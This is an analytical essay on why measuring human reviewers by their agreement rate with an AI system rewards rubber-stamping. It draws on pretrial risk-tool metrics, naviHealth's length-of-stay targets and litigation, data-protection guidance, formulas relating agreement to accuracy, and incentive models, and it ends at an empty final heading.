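# Measuring Human Overseers by Their Agreement with the AI

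## How agreement with an AI comes to be read as competence

Human oversight of AI means having a person check an AI system's output before it takes effect. For example, a judge sees a risk score before setting bail, a radiologist sees the software's marks on a scan, and a case manager at an insurer sees a predicted discharge date before deciding whether to press for more days of care. Organisations that employ many such people want to know which of them do the job well, partly because reviewing their decisions is expensive. They can usually measure how often each person agrees with the AI, but a high rate of agreement could reflect either skill or only a readiness to go along with it.

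Suppose a claims reviewer at an insurance company sees each claim alongside an AI's recommendation to pay or refuse it. She is the overseer, meaning a person who reviews an AI's output and can accept or change it. If she accepts the recommendation on 190 of 200 claims in a week, her agreement rate is 95%. Her override rate, the share of cases she decides against the AI, is 5%.

Her employer can learn very little from the click about how she reached her decision. She may have read the file, formed a view and found that it matched the AI's. Or she may have seen the verdict, remembered that the computer is usually right, and clicked accept. The second is deference, which means adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it, without making a judgement of her own. Someone who does this in all or nearly all cases is rubber-stamping. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even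 when other available evidence shows it is wrong, as when she accepts a verdict that a hospital letter in the file plainly contradicts. To tell these apart from good work, the employer needs ground truth, the correct answer to each claim, established without relying on the AI or on her.

### Why employers reach for it

Measuring agreement costs almost nothing. The software already stores the AI's verdict and the reviewer's final decision, so a manager can compare them the same day for every reviewer and every claim, without paying a panel to reread files. Most importantly, the manager doesn't need to know the right answer, which in claims work comes slowly or never.

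Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT described one such case in 2023, in a series that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. An algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th. More than a year later, a federal judge found the decision "at best, speculative". Private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests for care in 2023, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, and patients appealed only about 12% of the denials. More than 80% of those appeals succeeded. The other 88% of denials have no ruling, and we can't assume the same success rate for them, since people presumably appeal the ones that look worst. An employer who scored reviewers on appeal results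 would therefore have a small and probably unrepresentative sample, available only long after the decisions were made.

There is also a respectable argument that agreement is some evidence of competence. If the AI is right more often than the people who check it, a person who often disagrees with it is probably making mistakes. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* puts human experts at roughly 65% and the leading model of 2026 at roughly 94%. Someone who overrode that model on a third of the questions would be wrong in at least four out of five overrides, because the model gets only about 6% of the questions wrong. But the argument only counts against frequent overriding. A person who never overrides has the highest possible agreement rate and lets through all of the model's errors.

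### What organisations do with the number

An employer can act on agreement with the AI in several ways that are easily confused. It can score people on agreement and report the rate in performance reviews or an agency's annual figures. It can require a supervisor's signature only when a reviewer changes the AI's verdict, so that a reviewer who accepts it goes straight on to the next claim. Or it can oversee people less closely because they have agreed in the past, for instance by doing fewer audits of anyone whose rate has stayed above a threshold for six months.

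Scoring and exemption are both documented, in American pretrial services and at the care-management firm naviHealth, though the company disputes much of the account. No published official scheme appears to reward past agreement with lighter oversight. Perhaps nobody runs one, or employers who do treat it as an internal staffing matter and never write it up. An organisation can also end up with something close to such a scheme without designing one, and naviHealth may be an example.

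### Pretrial services in the United States

Pretrial services agencies interview people after arrest, estimate the risk that they will miss court or face a new charge, recommend release or detention to the judge, and supervise many of those the judge releases. The estimate usually comes from a scored questionnaire, which is much simpler than a modern AI model, but in both cases a tool recommends and a person decides.

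In October 2010 a network of agency directors set up a working group to decide what agencies should measure. The result was *Measuring What Matters* (2011), from the National Institute of Corrections, part of the US Department of Justice. It listed a "concurrence rate" among five outcome measures, alongside the share of defendants who made all their court dates and the share who stayed free of new charges.

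The concurrence rate is the share of defendants whose supervision level or detention status matches their assessed risk. An agency calculates it using a grid, with the assessed level (low, medium, high or no release) down the side and what the court ordered along the top. Defendants on the diagonal count as concurrent. Individual conditions need not match exactly, but the overall level must be comparable. For example, if the agency recommends release without conditions and the judge orders weekly reporting, the case does not count as concurrent. The rate includes only defendants who are legally eligible for pretrial release.

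The Institute justifies the rate on the grounds that supervision should match assessed risk, which it describes as a recognised best practice in criminal justice. On that view, the rate shows how well an agency helps courts match the two. Only the agency is scored, but judges make the decisions in the grid, so the agency's score rises when judges follow the tool more often.

Two points in the same National Institute of Corrections document make it hard to treat a high concurrence rate as a sign of good decisions. First, courts consider matters that most risk tools leave out, such as the strength of the evidence, so a judge who departs from the tool may have a reason that it doesn't include. Second, the Institute assumed, in parentheses, that agencies would not overtly fit their recommendations to what they expected the court to do. An agency that did so could raise its concurrence rate without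 changing any defendant's supervision.

A second measure, the recommendation rate, is closer to the claims reviewer's situation. It measures how often the agency's own staff follow the risk criteria in their recommendations, and an agency can calculate it from the percentage of overrides. In 2011 the Institute counted it as a performance measure, which describes how the agency works, rather than an outcome measure, which indicates whether the agency achieves its purpose.

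The second edition, published in 2021, moved the concurrence rate into the performance group too. The National Institute of Corrections explained that outcomes now follow the three principles of bail: maximising release, court appearance and public safety. The move fits these principles, since agreement with a risk tool is at most a means to those ends. It matters for anyone who borrows the idea, because the field with the longest official experience of scoring agreement no longer lists it as an outcome. State courts draw on these lists. For example, *Indiana Pretrial Outcome and Performance Measures* (2022), from the Pretrial Committee of the Judicial Conference of Indiana, combined the state's existing measures with those of the second edition.

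The 2021 edition also recommends that staff override the tool in 5 to 15% of their recommendations, and that a supervisor approve each override. An agency whose staff override in 1% of cases falls below this range, so the Institute does not treat near-total agreement as the ideal.

The approval rule is a clear case of exempting agreement from a check. Say that staff make 1,000 recommendations and override the tool in 100. A supervisor looks at those 100. The other 900 go to court without that second look, and among them is every case in which the tool was wrong and the staff member followed it. There is a decent reason to spend a supervisor's time this way, since an override replaces a tested rule with one person's discretion, and discretion can let in favouritism or prejudice. Still, the supervisor never sees the errors of deference, and a tired employee finds that disagreeing takes more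 work than agreeing. (How bail judges themselves respond to risk tools is a separate matter, with a good deal of data behind it.)

### The naviHealth targets

The best-documented case of a company applying such a measure to individual employees is naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of US public insurance for older and disabled people. Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in a nursing home. Case managers, many of them nurses and therapists, run the algorithm and follow the patient's progress. They can press for more days or refer the case to a physician who can end payment.

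Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained set a 2022 target for case managers to keep stays within 3% of the projected days. The company narrowed this to less than 1% for 2023. The target applied to the combined days of all a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay 101 days at most.

This is a ceiling on a total, not quite an agreement rate. A case manager who kept one patient ten days longer than projected and saw another leave ten days early would meet it perfectly, despite having gone against the algorithm twice. Like an agreement rate, though, it treats the algorithm's output as the correct answer, and the calculation doesn't include whether a patient was fit to go home.

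Former employees said that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules covered the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. A training document included a reply to use with nursing homes that resisted a discharge: "Why would this patient be any different?" A nursing home could fairly answer that the projection rests on an average and some patients are sicker than average. Several former employees thought the algorithm itself was useful but objected to how managers used it.

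UnitedHealth rejects the account and told STAT that it neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives staff incentives to do so, and that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson described the 1% target as one of several metrics, based on company-wide data and never used alone to judge an employee. A spokesperson said that the document with the question about patients was meant to elicit evidence from nursing homes, and that supervisors would look into the possible reasons when case managers missed the target.

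Even by the company's account, case managers drew extra scrutiny if their patients stayed longer than projected, and avoided scrutiny on that ground if they kept within the projection. In practice this was close to lighter oversight for people who agreed with the AI, at least if the extra scrutiny was real, though nobody at naviHealth described it that way. The evidence for the targets is stronger than the evidence for the threat of dismissal. The targets appear in internal documents, and the company's reply was about how it used them. The threat of dismissal rests mainly on the accounts of three former case managers, two of them anonymous.

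Patients and their families sued in November 2023, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but he let two contract claims go ahead. Those two claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) argued that case managers' metrics had no bearing on the case. A case manager (the court papers use "care coordinator") may approve care but may not deny it. Only physicians can deny care, and the company, which has about 122 of them, says they do so without relying on nH Predict. On paper, then, the extra check applies to denial, the decision that agrees with the algorithm when the projected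 date arrives.

The staff Ross and Herman interviewed said instead that requests for more days met resistance, and that managers questioned whether people who repeatedly made them needed retraining. One supervisor told staff that a physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said that it did not know of that complaint and that it trains physicians to read the whole file.

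The US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs access to the metrics. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, requires the company to hand over documents on how it has evaluated, paid and disciplined its post-acute care coordinators since November 2017. The ruling concerns the relevance of these documents, and no court has yet decided whether the targets led to wrongful denials. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes Optum as saying that the suit "has no merit".

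The case is still far from a decision. In May the same court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and said the case should be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). On 1 September it moved one expert deadline and told the parties to propose new dates for others (*Minute Entry*, 2026), so the trial may be delayed. Potter, a critic of the industry, noted in late September that Humana, another naviHealth client, faces a similar class action.

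Since 2024, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services has required insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. The agency told STAT that software may help to predict a length of stay, but that an insurer cannot end care on the prediction alone and a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. That statement covers the grounds for a denial, but not the targets an employer sets for the staff who prepare the case.

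### Regulators who read agreement as a warning

Data-protection authorities may see a high agreement rate as a possible sign that the human is not exercising judgment. European law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person, and a company cannot avoid the restriction by adding a token human. If the claims reviewer approves the AI's decisions without examining them, those decisions may legally count as automated even though a human formally reviews them.

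The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote in 2019 that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation and that they need the authority and competence to go against it. It also wanted companies to monitor for this. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), a law firm's summary, says risk reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. It adds that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the AI, which is hard to reconcile with a 1% target.

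The flag depends on both high agreement and a lack of recorded reasons, and the lack of reasons matters more. A reviewer who agrees with the AI 99% of the time isn't flagged if they have written a reasoned note on every file. High agreement alone can hardly justify more than a closer look, since a careful person checking a very accurate AI will agree with it nearly always. Guidance from ADGM, the Abu Dhabi financial centre, similarly calls for recording how often reviewers accept or reject the output, recording why, and flagging routine agreement.

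When the ICO examined automated recruitment tools, most employers believed that the tools only supported human decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that, on the evidence, these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. The cause may not be the individual reviewer. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, tells organisations to give reviewers training, independence and a manageable caseload. One naviHealth case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly. Someone with that caseload will tend to agree with the algorithm for lack of time, and the resulting high agreement rate will look like competence.

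The British rules are still changing. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) described new draft guidance on automated decisions under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and pointed to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the guidance as requiring a decision-maker who has real authority, understands the basis of the output and can challenge or override it.

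Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, to build them so that human overseers can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse the output. Article 14 sets no maximum agreement rate. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most high-risk duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. According to the World Economic Forum article, such rules are probably not enough, because a right to intervene is of little use to people who can no longer tell when to intervene, and they lose that ability as the AI takes over the work they used to practise on.

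The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, sets a stricter test by defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. A reviewer with a 100% agreement rate cannot meet that definition, however carefully she reads, because she changes none of the AI's decisions. The reviewer at 95% might meet it, but her agreement rate alone is not enough to tell. Judging her oversight would also require knowing which of her ten overrides were right and how many of the 190 verdicts she accepted were wrong.

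## What an agreement rate measures and whom a threshold selects

The claims reviewer's decision is correct if she accepts a right verdict from the AI or changes a wrong one. If she changes a right verdict or accepts a wrong one, the claimant gets the wrong answer. Her agreement rate counts every verdict she accepts, so accepting a wrong one raises it as much as accepting a right one.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on separating these four results, because research on AI-assisted decisions often treats following the AI and deciding well as the same thing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, similarly objects to using alignment with the AI as the only measure, because alignment doesn't show when people were right or how the advice influenced them.

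### The two formulas

For yes/no cases, three numbers are enough to work out both how often an overseer agrees with the AI and how often she is right. The AI's accuracy, *a*, is the share of cases it gets right. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the AI's wrong verdicts that the overseer corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the AI's right verdicts that she changes to a wrong answer. With only two possible answers, changing a wrong verdict always produces the right one. Then:

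agreement = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The term *a*(1 − *f*), which appears in both lines, is the share of all cases in which the AI was right and the overseer left its verdict alone. The term (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) is the share in which the AI was wrong and she let the error through, and it raises her agreement. The term (1 − *a*)*c* is the share in which she caught the error, and each catch raises her accuracy by exactly as much as it lowers her agreement.

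Agreement minus accuracy is (1 − *a*)(1 − 2*c*), so if the AI makes any errors, the two rates are equal only for someone who catches exactly half of them. Agreement overstates the accuracy of anyone who catches fewer and understates the accuracy of anyone who catches more. It still has some value as a measure because a false override lowers both rates, but it also rises when someone accepts a wrong answer.

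### Four overseers and a 95% threshold

Suppose the AI is right on 90% of claims, and four people each review 1,000 of them.

| Overseer | Catch rate | False override rate | Agreement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamper | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Weak, defers in nine cases of ten | 0.07 | 0.03 | 96.6% | 88% |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Skilled | 0.95 | 0.05 | 86% | 95% |

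The weak overseer judges one claim in ten for herself and gets 70% of those right, so she catches 7% of the AI's errors and overturns 3% of its right answers. She does slightly worse than someone who never reads a file.

If the employer relaxes checks on everyone above 95% agreement, the two least accurate of the four overseers qualify: the rubber-stamper and the weak overseer. A threshold of 88% would also admit the perfect overseer but still exclude the skilled one, and at 85% all four would qualify.

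The perfect overseer disagrees with the AI exactly when it is wrong, so her agreement rate equals the AI's accuracy, *a*. Any threshold above *a* therefore excludes her, and it also limits how accurate the people who pass can be. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, an overseer with 95% agreement can correct at most 50 of them, so her accuracy can't exceed 95%. In general, a threshold *t* above *a* caps accuracy at 1 − (*t* − *a*). The employer often has only a rough idea of *a* and may not realise that the threshold is above it.

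The same reasoning applies to the reviewer who accepted 190 of 200 claims. If the AI was right on 180 of the 200, she accepted at least ten of its 20 errors, even if all ten of her overrides were correct.

Below the cap, overseers with the same agreement rate can differ widely in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. Her accuracy could be anything from 33.3%, if she overrides only right answers, to 100%, if she overrides only wrong ones. The range narrows as agreement approaches 100%. At 100%, her accuracy equals the AI's, so the employer knows how accurate she is but also knows that she has added nothing.

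All of this follows from the definitions, but finding out how many overseers of each kind a real workplace employs requires data.

### Correcting for chance doesn't help

One alternative to the raw rate is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each gave their usual share of yes answers at random. This correction is useful when nearly all claims deserve payment, because two people who approve nearly everything will match most of the time without reading anything.

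The rubber-stamper agrees with the AI because she copies it, not by chance, so her kappa is 1, the highest possible value, whatever the mix of claims. If half the claims deserve payment and everyone's error rates are the same for good and bad claims, chance agreement is 50% for all four overseers. The kappas are then 1.00 for the rubber-stamper, 0.93 for the weak overseer, 0.80 for the perfect one and 0.72 for the skilled one. Correcting for chance leaves the order unchanged. If 90% of claims deserve payment, the perfect overseer's kappa drops to 0.59 while the weak one's falls only to 0.89, so the correction makes the comparison worse.

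### When accepting everything is the better policy

There is a serious case for wanting people to defer to the AI. An overseer improves on it only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which means (1 − *a*)*c* must be greater than *af*. Her catch rate *c* divided by her false override rate *f* must therefore exceed *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 9 for an AI that is right 90% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

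The skilled overseer in the table has a ratio of 19. If she reviews 10,000 claims from an AI that is 99% accurate, she catches 95 of its 100 errors but wrongly overturns 495 of its 9,900 right answers, so final accuracy falls from 99% to 95%. A software update that makes the AI more accurate could therefore make her oversight harmful even if her skill stays the same, at least if every mistake matters equally.

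The two kinds of error often do unequal harm. Suppose the AI's errors are mostly wrongful refusals of care, while the overseer's false overrides mostly pay claims that the insurer didn't owe. Ignoring the cost of her time, her work is still worthwhile if a missed AI error does more than about 5.2 times as much harm as a false override (495 divided by 95). The actual ratio depends on the job, and somebody has to decide it openly, because neither the agreement rate nor the accuracy rate includes it.

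People can fall well short of the break-even point, as Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. Participants saw a verdict from GPT-5.1 for each listing. Three automotive experts had established the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75%. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They changed a right verdict in 20.8% of all trials and a wrong one in 9.7%, so their false override rate was about 0.28 and their catch rate about 0.39. To break even, they needed to be three times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one, but they were only 1.4 times as likely. Average accuracy in the four experimental groups ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%,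 so every group would have done better by accepting every verdict.

One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, each with an explanation. Agreement was about 65% in the group that saw only the overall verdict and 74% in the group with the most information, and accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. But the catch rate fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The researchers couldn't distinguish the differences in catching errors from chance, and they found no sign that the extra information helped people tell good advice from bad. People agreed more often, and because the AI was usually right, this made them more accurate.

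Such a result is easy to predict from the formulas. In an earlier conference paper, *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, Schoeffer et al. point out that if people's overrides are unrelated to whether the AI is right, following it more "blindly" raises expected accuracy. In the notation here, *c* then equals *f*, and each override is more likely to do harm than good whenever *a* is above one half.

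So agreement can track accuracy quite well when the AI is better than the people checking it. Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers and appraisers, so their figures may not apply well to experts, but many organisations do ask non-experts to check capable systems. I still don't think such an organisation should reward agreement, because it would be paying a person to get the AI's own accuracy. If the law allows, it could get the same accuracy more cheaply by letting the AI decide those cases alone, and the person could spend her time on cases where she catches errors.

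### If nobody deferred

The picture changes if people judge without copying the AI. Let *h* be the overseer's own accuracy, and assume that her errors are independent of the AI's, so that she is no more likely to go wrong on a claim because the AI did. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

The agreement rate rises with the overseer's accuracy, *h*, as long as the AI's accuracy, *a*, is more than one half. With a 90% accurate AI, an overseer who is right 70% of the time agrees with it on 66% of cases. Agreement rises to 74% for an overseer who is 80% accurate, 82% at 90% accuracy, and 90% at 100%. Under these conditions, a manager who ranked people by agreement would rank them correctly by skill without knowing any of the right answers. Field data are needed to show whether this holds for real experts who judge blind, meaning before they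 see the AI's answer.

The independence assumption matters a lot. Suppose two people are each right 90% of the time, like the AI. The first makes exactly the AI's mistakes, perhaps because the same badly written hospital letters mislead both. She agrees with the AI on 100% of cases without ever deferring to it, and catches none of its errors. The second errs on unrelated cases, so she agrees with the AI on 82% of cases and catches 90% of its errors. Although the two are equally accurate, only the second helps find the AI's mistakes, and her agreement rate is lower.

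In most workplaces the overseer sees the AI's verdict before deciding, and she may defer on some cases and judge others herself. Her agreement rate then depends on two unknowns, how often she defers and how good her own judgement is. The skilled overseer who never defers agrees with the AI on 86% of cases, but so does someone who defers on about 59% of cases and whose own judgement is right only 70% of the time. Their final accuracies are 95% and about 82%, respectively.

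Recording a person's first answer before showing the AI's helps to separate the two, but only in some cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first answer already matched the AI's. The skilled overseer's first answer differs from the AI's in only 14% of cases, so only those cases can show how she responds to its advice.

### Paying people to agree

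So far the overseers have behaved the same way regardless of how their employer scores them. Once agreeing with the AI earns them pay or fewer checks, they have a reason to agree more often.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains why employees might tell a boss what the boss already thinks, even if neither is vain or foolish. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the model in plain words. A boss needs to know some quantity, such as the best setting for part of a design. An employee can estimate it, and the harder he works, the more precise his estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate, and nobody will ever learn the true value. To get any effort, the boss has to pay the employee according to how close his estimate comes to the boss's own.

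This works as long as the employee knows nothing about the boss's opinion. His best guess at what the boss believes is then his best guess at the truth, so he earns most by working hard and reporting honestly. Now suppose his own work points to 40, but he has heard that the boss favours 60. He now earns most by reporting a number somewhere in between, which gives the boss a worse estimate of the truth. He may also spend time finding out what the boss thinks instead of studying the problem.

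Prendergast concludes that the conformity comes from the firm's own need to motivate people, and that it wastes information even when workers don't mind risk. A firm may do best to drop incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. It is also likely to centralise more decisions than it otherwise would.

An overseer with the AI's verdict in front of her can see the answer that earns the reward, whereas Prendergast's employee has only a hint of it. If she gets credit for matching the verdict, she can earn full credit by clicking accept without reading the file. Reading it can only take up her time or lead her to disagree. *Why Yes Men* makes a related criticism of Prendergast's model as an account of real offices. In the model, a boss who revealed his estimate before the work began would lose all power to reward effort, so he should hide it until the last moment. Yet real bosses with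 yes-men usually make their views plain. The post suggests that many of them are themselves judged by their own bosses on whether their staff agree with them. By the same logic, a manager who chose the AI has a reason to like high agreement, since frequent overrides make the purchase look bad.

The analogy is limited because the boss's estimate in the model is worse than the employee's, whereas the AI may be better than the overseer. The effect of a threshold therefore depends on the overseer's own accuracy. Suppose that everyone defers on just enough randomly chosen cases to reach 95% agreement with a 90% accurate AI. A perfect overseer has to defer on half her cases, and her accuracy drops from 100% to 95%. The skilled overseer defers on about 64% and drops from 95% to about 92%. But someone whose own judgement is right only 70% of the time defers on about 85% and improves to 87%. The threshold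 pulls everyone towards the AI's accuracy, which improves the worst overseers but wastes the skill of the best, whom the scheme was presumably meant to find.

*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) disputes that honesty and effort are at odds, and argues that a well-designed contract can get both from the worker with no loss of efficiency. If this is right, yes-men result from particular pay rules, and an employer can choose better ones. A simple reward for matching an answer that the employee can already see encourages neither effort nor honesty.

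### Deference without bias or bonuses

Overseers may also stop checking when nobody rewards agreement. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional, and people who write about automation bias tend to see it as a lapse of attention. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that a fully rational worker can also stop checking.

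Their worker chooses how likely she is to hand a task to the AI, and how much effort to put into checking the result. If she hands the task over, the chance of success is

*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × (chance that she detects an error) × *p*_w

where *p*ₐ is the AI's chance of getting the task right and *p*_w is her own. The AI succeeds, or it fails and she notices, redoes the work and gets it right. More effort improves detection, but each extra bit of effort helps less and costs more. She weighs the personal benefit of success and the personal loss from failure against her effort.

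The return on a given amount of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate. Huang and colleagues also find that behaviour changes in jumps. A worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks she hands over to the AI, so she does best by handing over all of them or none. Two workers who differ only slightly in their ability to detect errors can therefore behave quite differently, with one checking the AI's work and the other accepting it unread. Accepting it unread may hurt the employer even when it benefits the worker, because the employer usually has more at stake when a task fails.

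The model leaves out false overrides (*f* is zero in the terms used above), so checking can never spoil a right answer. Even with this assumption in favour of human checking, some workers stop checking. Near the point where behaviour jumps, an agreement threshold would pick out the people who had stopped. The model is theoretical, although Huang and colleagues apply it to real data as an illustration.

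Any reward for agreement or blame for disagreement adds to this. For example, a judge who goes against a risk tool may have to answer for the result in a way that a judge who follows it does not.

### Comparing overseers with each other

An employer who distrusts agreement with the AI might compare reviewers with one another instead. Economists and computer scientists have studied this idea as peer prediction. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) describes it as paying people according to how their reports correlate with other people's, without needing the right answer. Common uses include students grading each other's essays and online workers labeling images.

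The method assumes that people have only their private impressions in common. If you read an essay and think it's good, your best guess is that another reader does too, so you do best to report that it's good. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, considered what happens when people can also see something easier to judge, such as an essay's length, formatting and grammar, which every student can take in at a glance. If all the graders base their marks on these, their marks will match even if none of them has read the essay.

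Gao and colleagues proved two results about payment rules that use only people's reports and work without advance knowledge of how those reports relate to each other. For any such rule, honest, careful reporting is not the best outcome for everyone in some situations. And if careful reading takes effort while reading an easy signal takes none, there are situations in which everyone is better off reporting the easy signal. The proof uses an easy signal with exactly the same statistical pattern as the careful one. Because the rule depends only on reports, it has to pay the same for both, and people who use the easy signal save the effort of careful reading.

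An AI's verdict on a shared screen is a nearly ideal signal for reviewers who want to agree without checking the claims, because reading it takes almost no effort and everyone sees the same one. Two reviewers who always accept it match each other 100% of the time, while two independent reviewers who are each right on 95% of claims match on only 90.5%. Some payment rules in this literature subtract the agreement that would be unsurprising given each person's other answers, much as kappa does. If half the verdicts are yes, the copying pair still scores higher under such a rule, at 0.50 compared with about 0.41 for the independent pair. Unlike an essay's formatting, the AI's verdict is usually right, so 90% of the copying pair's decisions are correct, but all of the AI's errors remain.

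The experimental evidence is mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a very simple peer-prediction game that displayed the possible earnings. They soon coordinated on untrue answers that paid better. People who received no reward for matching were more often truthful. Finding the truth took no effort in that game, unlike in most oversight work, and players had many rounds to learn to coordinate. Gao and colleagues cite other experiments in which people did report truthfully.

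Their remedy is to check some reports against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and to pay a flat amount for the rest. They showed that this makes careful, honest reporting each person's best choice whatever the others do. The peer-prediction rules they examined, when combined with spot checks, need at least as many trusted checks to make honesty the most attractive outcome for everyone. According to the paper, a grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

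Their condition for effort to pay carries over easily to an overseer. Say that she gets a bonus for each audited decision that proves right. Reading the file raises her chance of being right from 90%, the AI's accuracy, to 95%, her own. Reading is worth her while if

(audit rate) × 0.05 × (bonus) is greater than the cost of her effort.

If reading a file takes effort she values at 1% of the bonus, the employer must audit more than 20% of cases to make reading worthwhile for her. With an AI that is 94% accurate, reading improves accuracy by only one percentage point, and even auditing every case would barely be enough. Once the AI is as accurate as she is, no audit rate is enough, at least with a bonus that treats all errors alike.

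### How fewer audits protect deference

Rewarding agreement with lighter oversight lowers the audit rate for the people who agree most. If an overseer needs an audit rate above 20% to make reading worthwhile, and her agreement record lowers it to 1%, she no longer has a reason to read. Gao and colleagues' proof assumes that the chance of a check doesn't depend on what people report. They suggest that varying it with the reports might help detect and punish people who coordinate on uninformative answers. That would presumably mean checking more where everyone agrees without apparent effort, whereas a scheme that rewards agreement checks less there.

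The scheme also distorts the evidence the employer would need to notice the problem. Suppose a company audits a random 10% of each reviewer's claims, but only 1% for anyone above 95% agreement. Over 1,000 claims, the rubber-stamper lets through 100 errors, and the ten audits of her work will find about one. The skilled overseer makes 50 errors, and her 100 audits will find about five, so the better reviewer has five times as many mistakes on record. Dividing by the number of audits gives error rates of about 10% for the rubber-stamper and 5% for the skilled overseer, which ranks them correctly. But with only ten audits, the company will find no errors in the rubber-stamper's work about a third of the time. The threshold then appears to have picked the right person, and the company may well extend it.

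The problem is worse if supervisors review only overrides, as under the approval rule for pretrial staff. The skilled overseer overrides the AI 140 times and is wrong in 45 of those cases, so her supervisor sees an error rate of almost a third, while the rubber-stamper has no overrides to review. The supervisor also cannot calculate a catch rate, because that requires knowing how many of the AI's errors the overseer missed.

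The AI may also get worse, perhaps because the mix of claims has changed. If its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the rubber-stamper still agrees with it every time, and her errors double. The skilled overseer's agreement falls from 86% to 77%. Her falling score is the company's best warning that the AI has got worse, but under the scheme the company would treat it as a reason to check up on her.

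Prat (2002), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, gives a more general reason to worry about observing people's decisions but not the outcomes. In his model, an expert receives private information, acts, and hopes to keep the job. The employer can observe the consequence, the action, or both. If the employer sees the action, and one action looks much more like what a good expert would do, every expert is tempted to take it regardless of what they know. The employer then gets worse decisions and learns less about who is good, although seeing the action would otherwise help to judge the expert. This happens only under a certain condition, which Prat states exactly.

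He also found that observing actions and observing consequences complement each other. Someone who takes the impressive action without the information to justify it will get bad results more often, so the pretence becomes less worthwhile as results come to light more reliably. An employer who sees fewer consequences should therefore, if anything, put less weight on actions. An employer who cuts audits for high agreers but keeps tracking their agreement does the opposite.

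The loop described here is derived from the arithmetic and from these models, which include no data on a real workforce going through it. The simplest way to break the loop is to keep auditing a random sample of the decisions in which the overseer agreed with the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this specifically to find rubber-stamping, and also recommends that overseers document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.

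### Rewarding overrides instead

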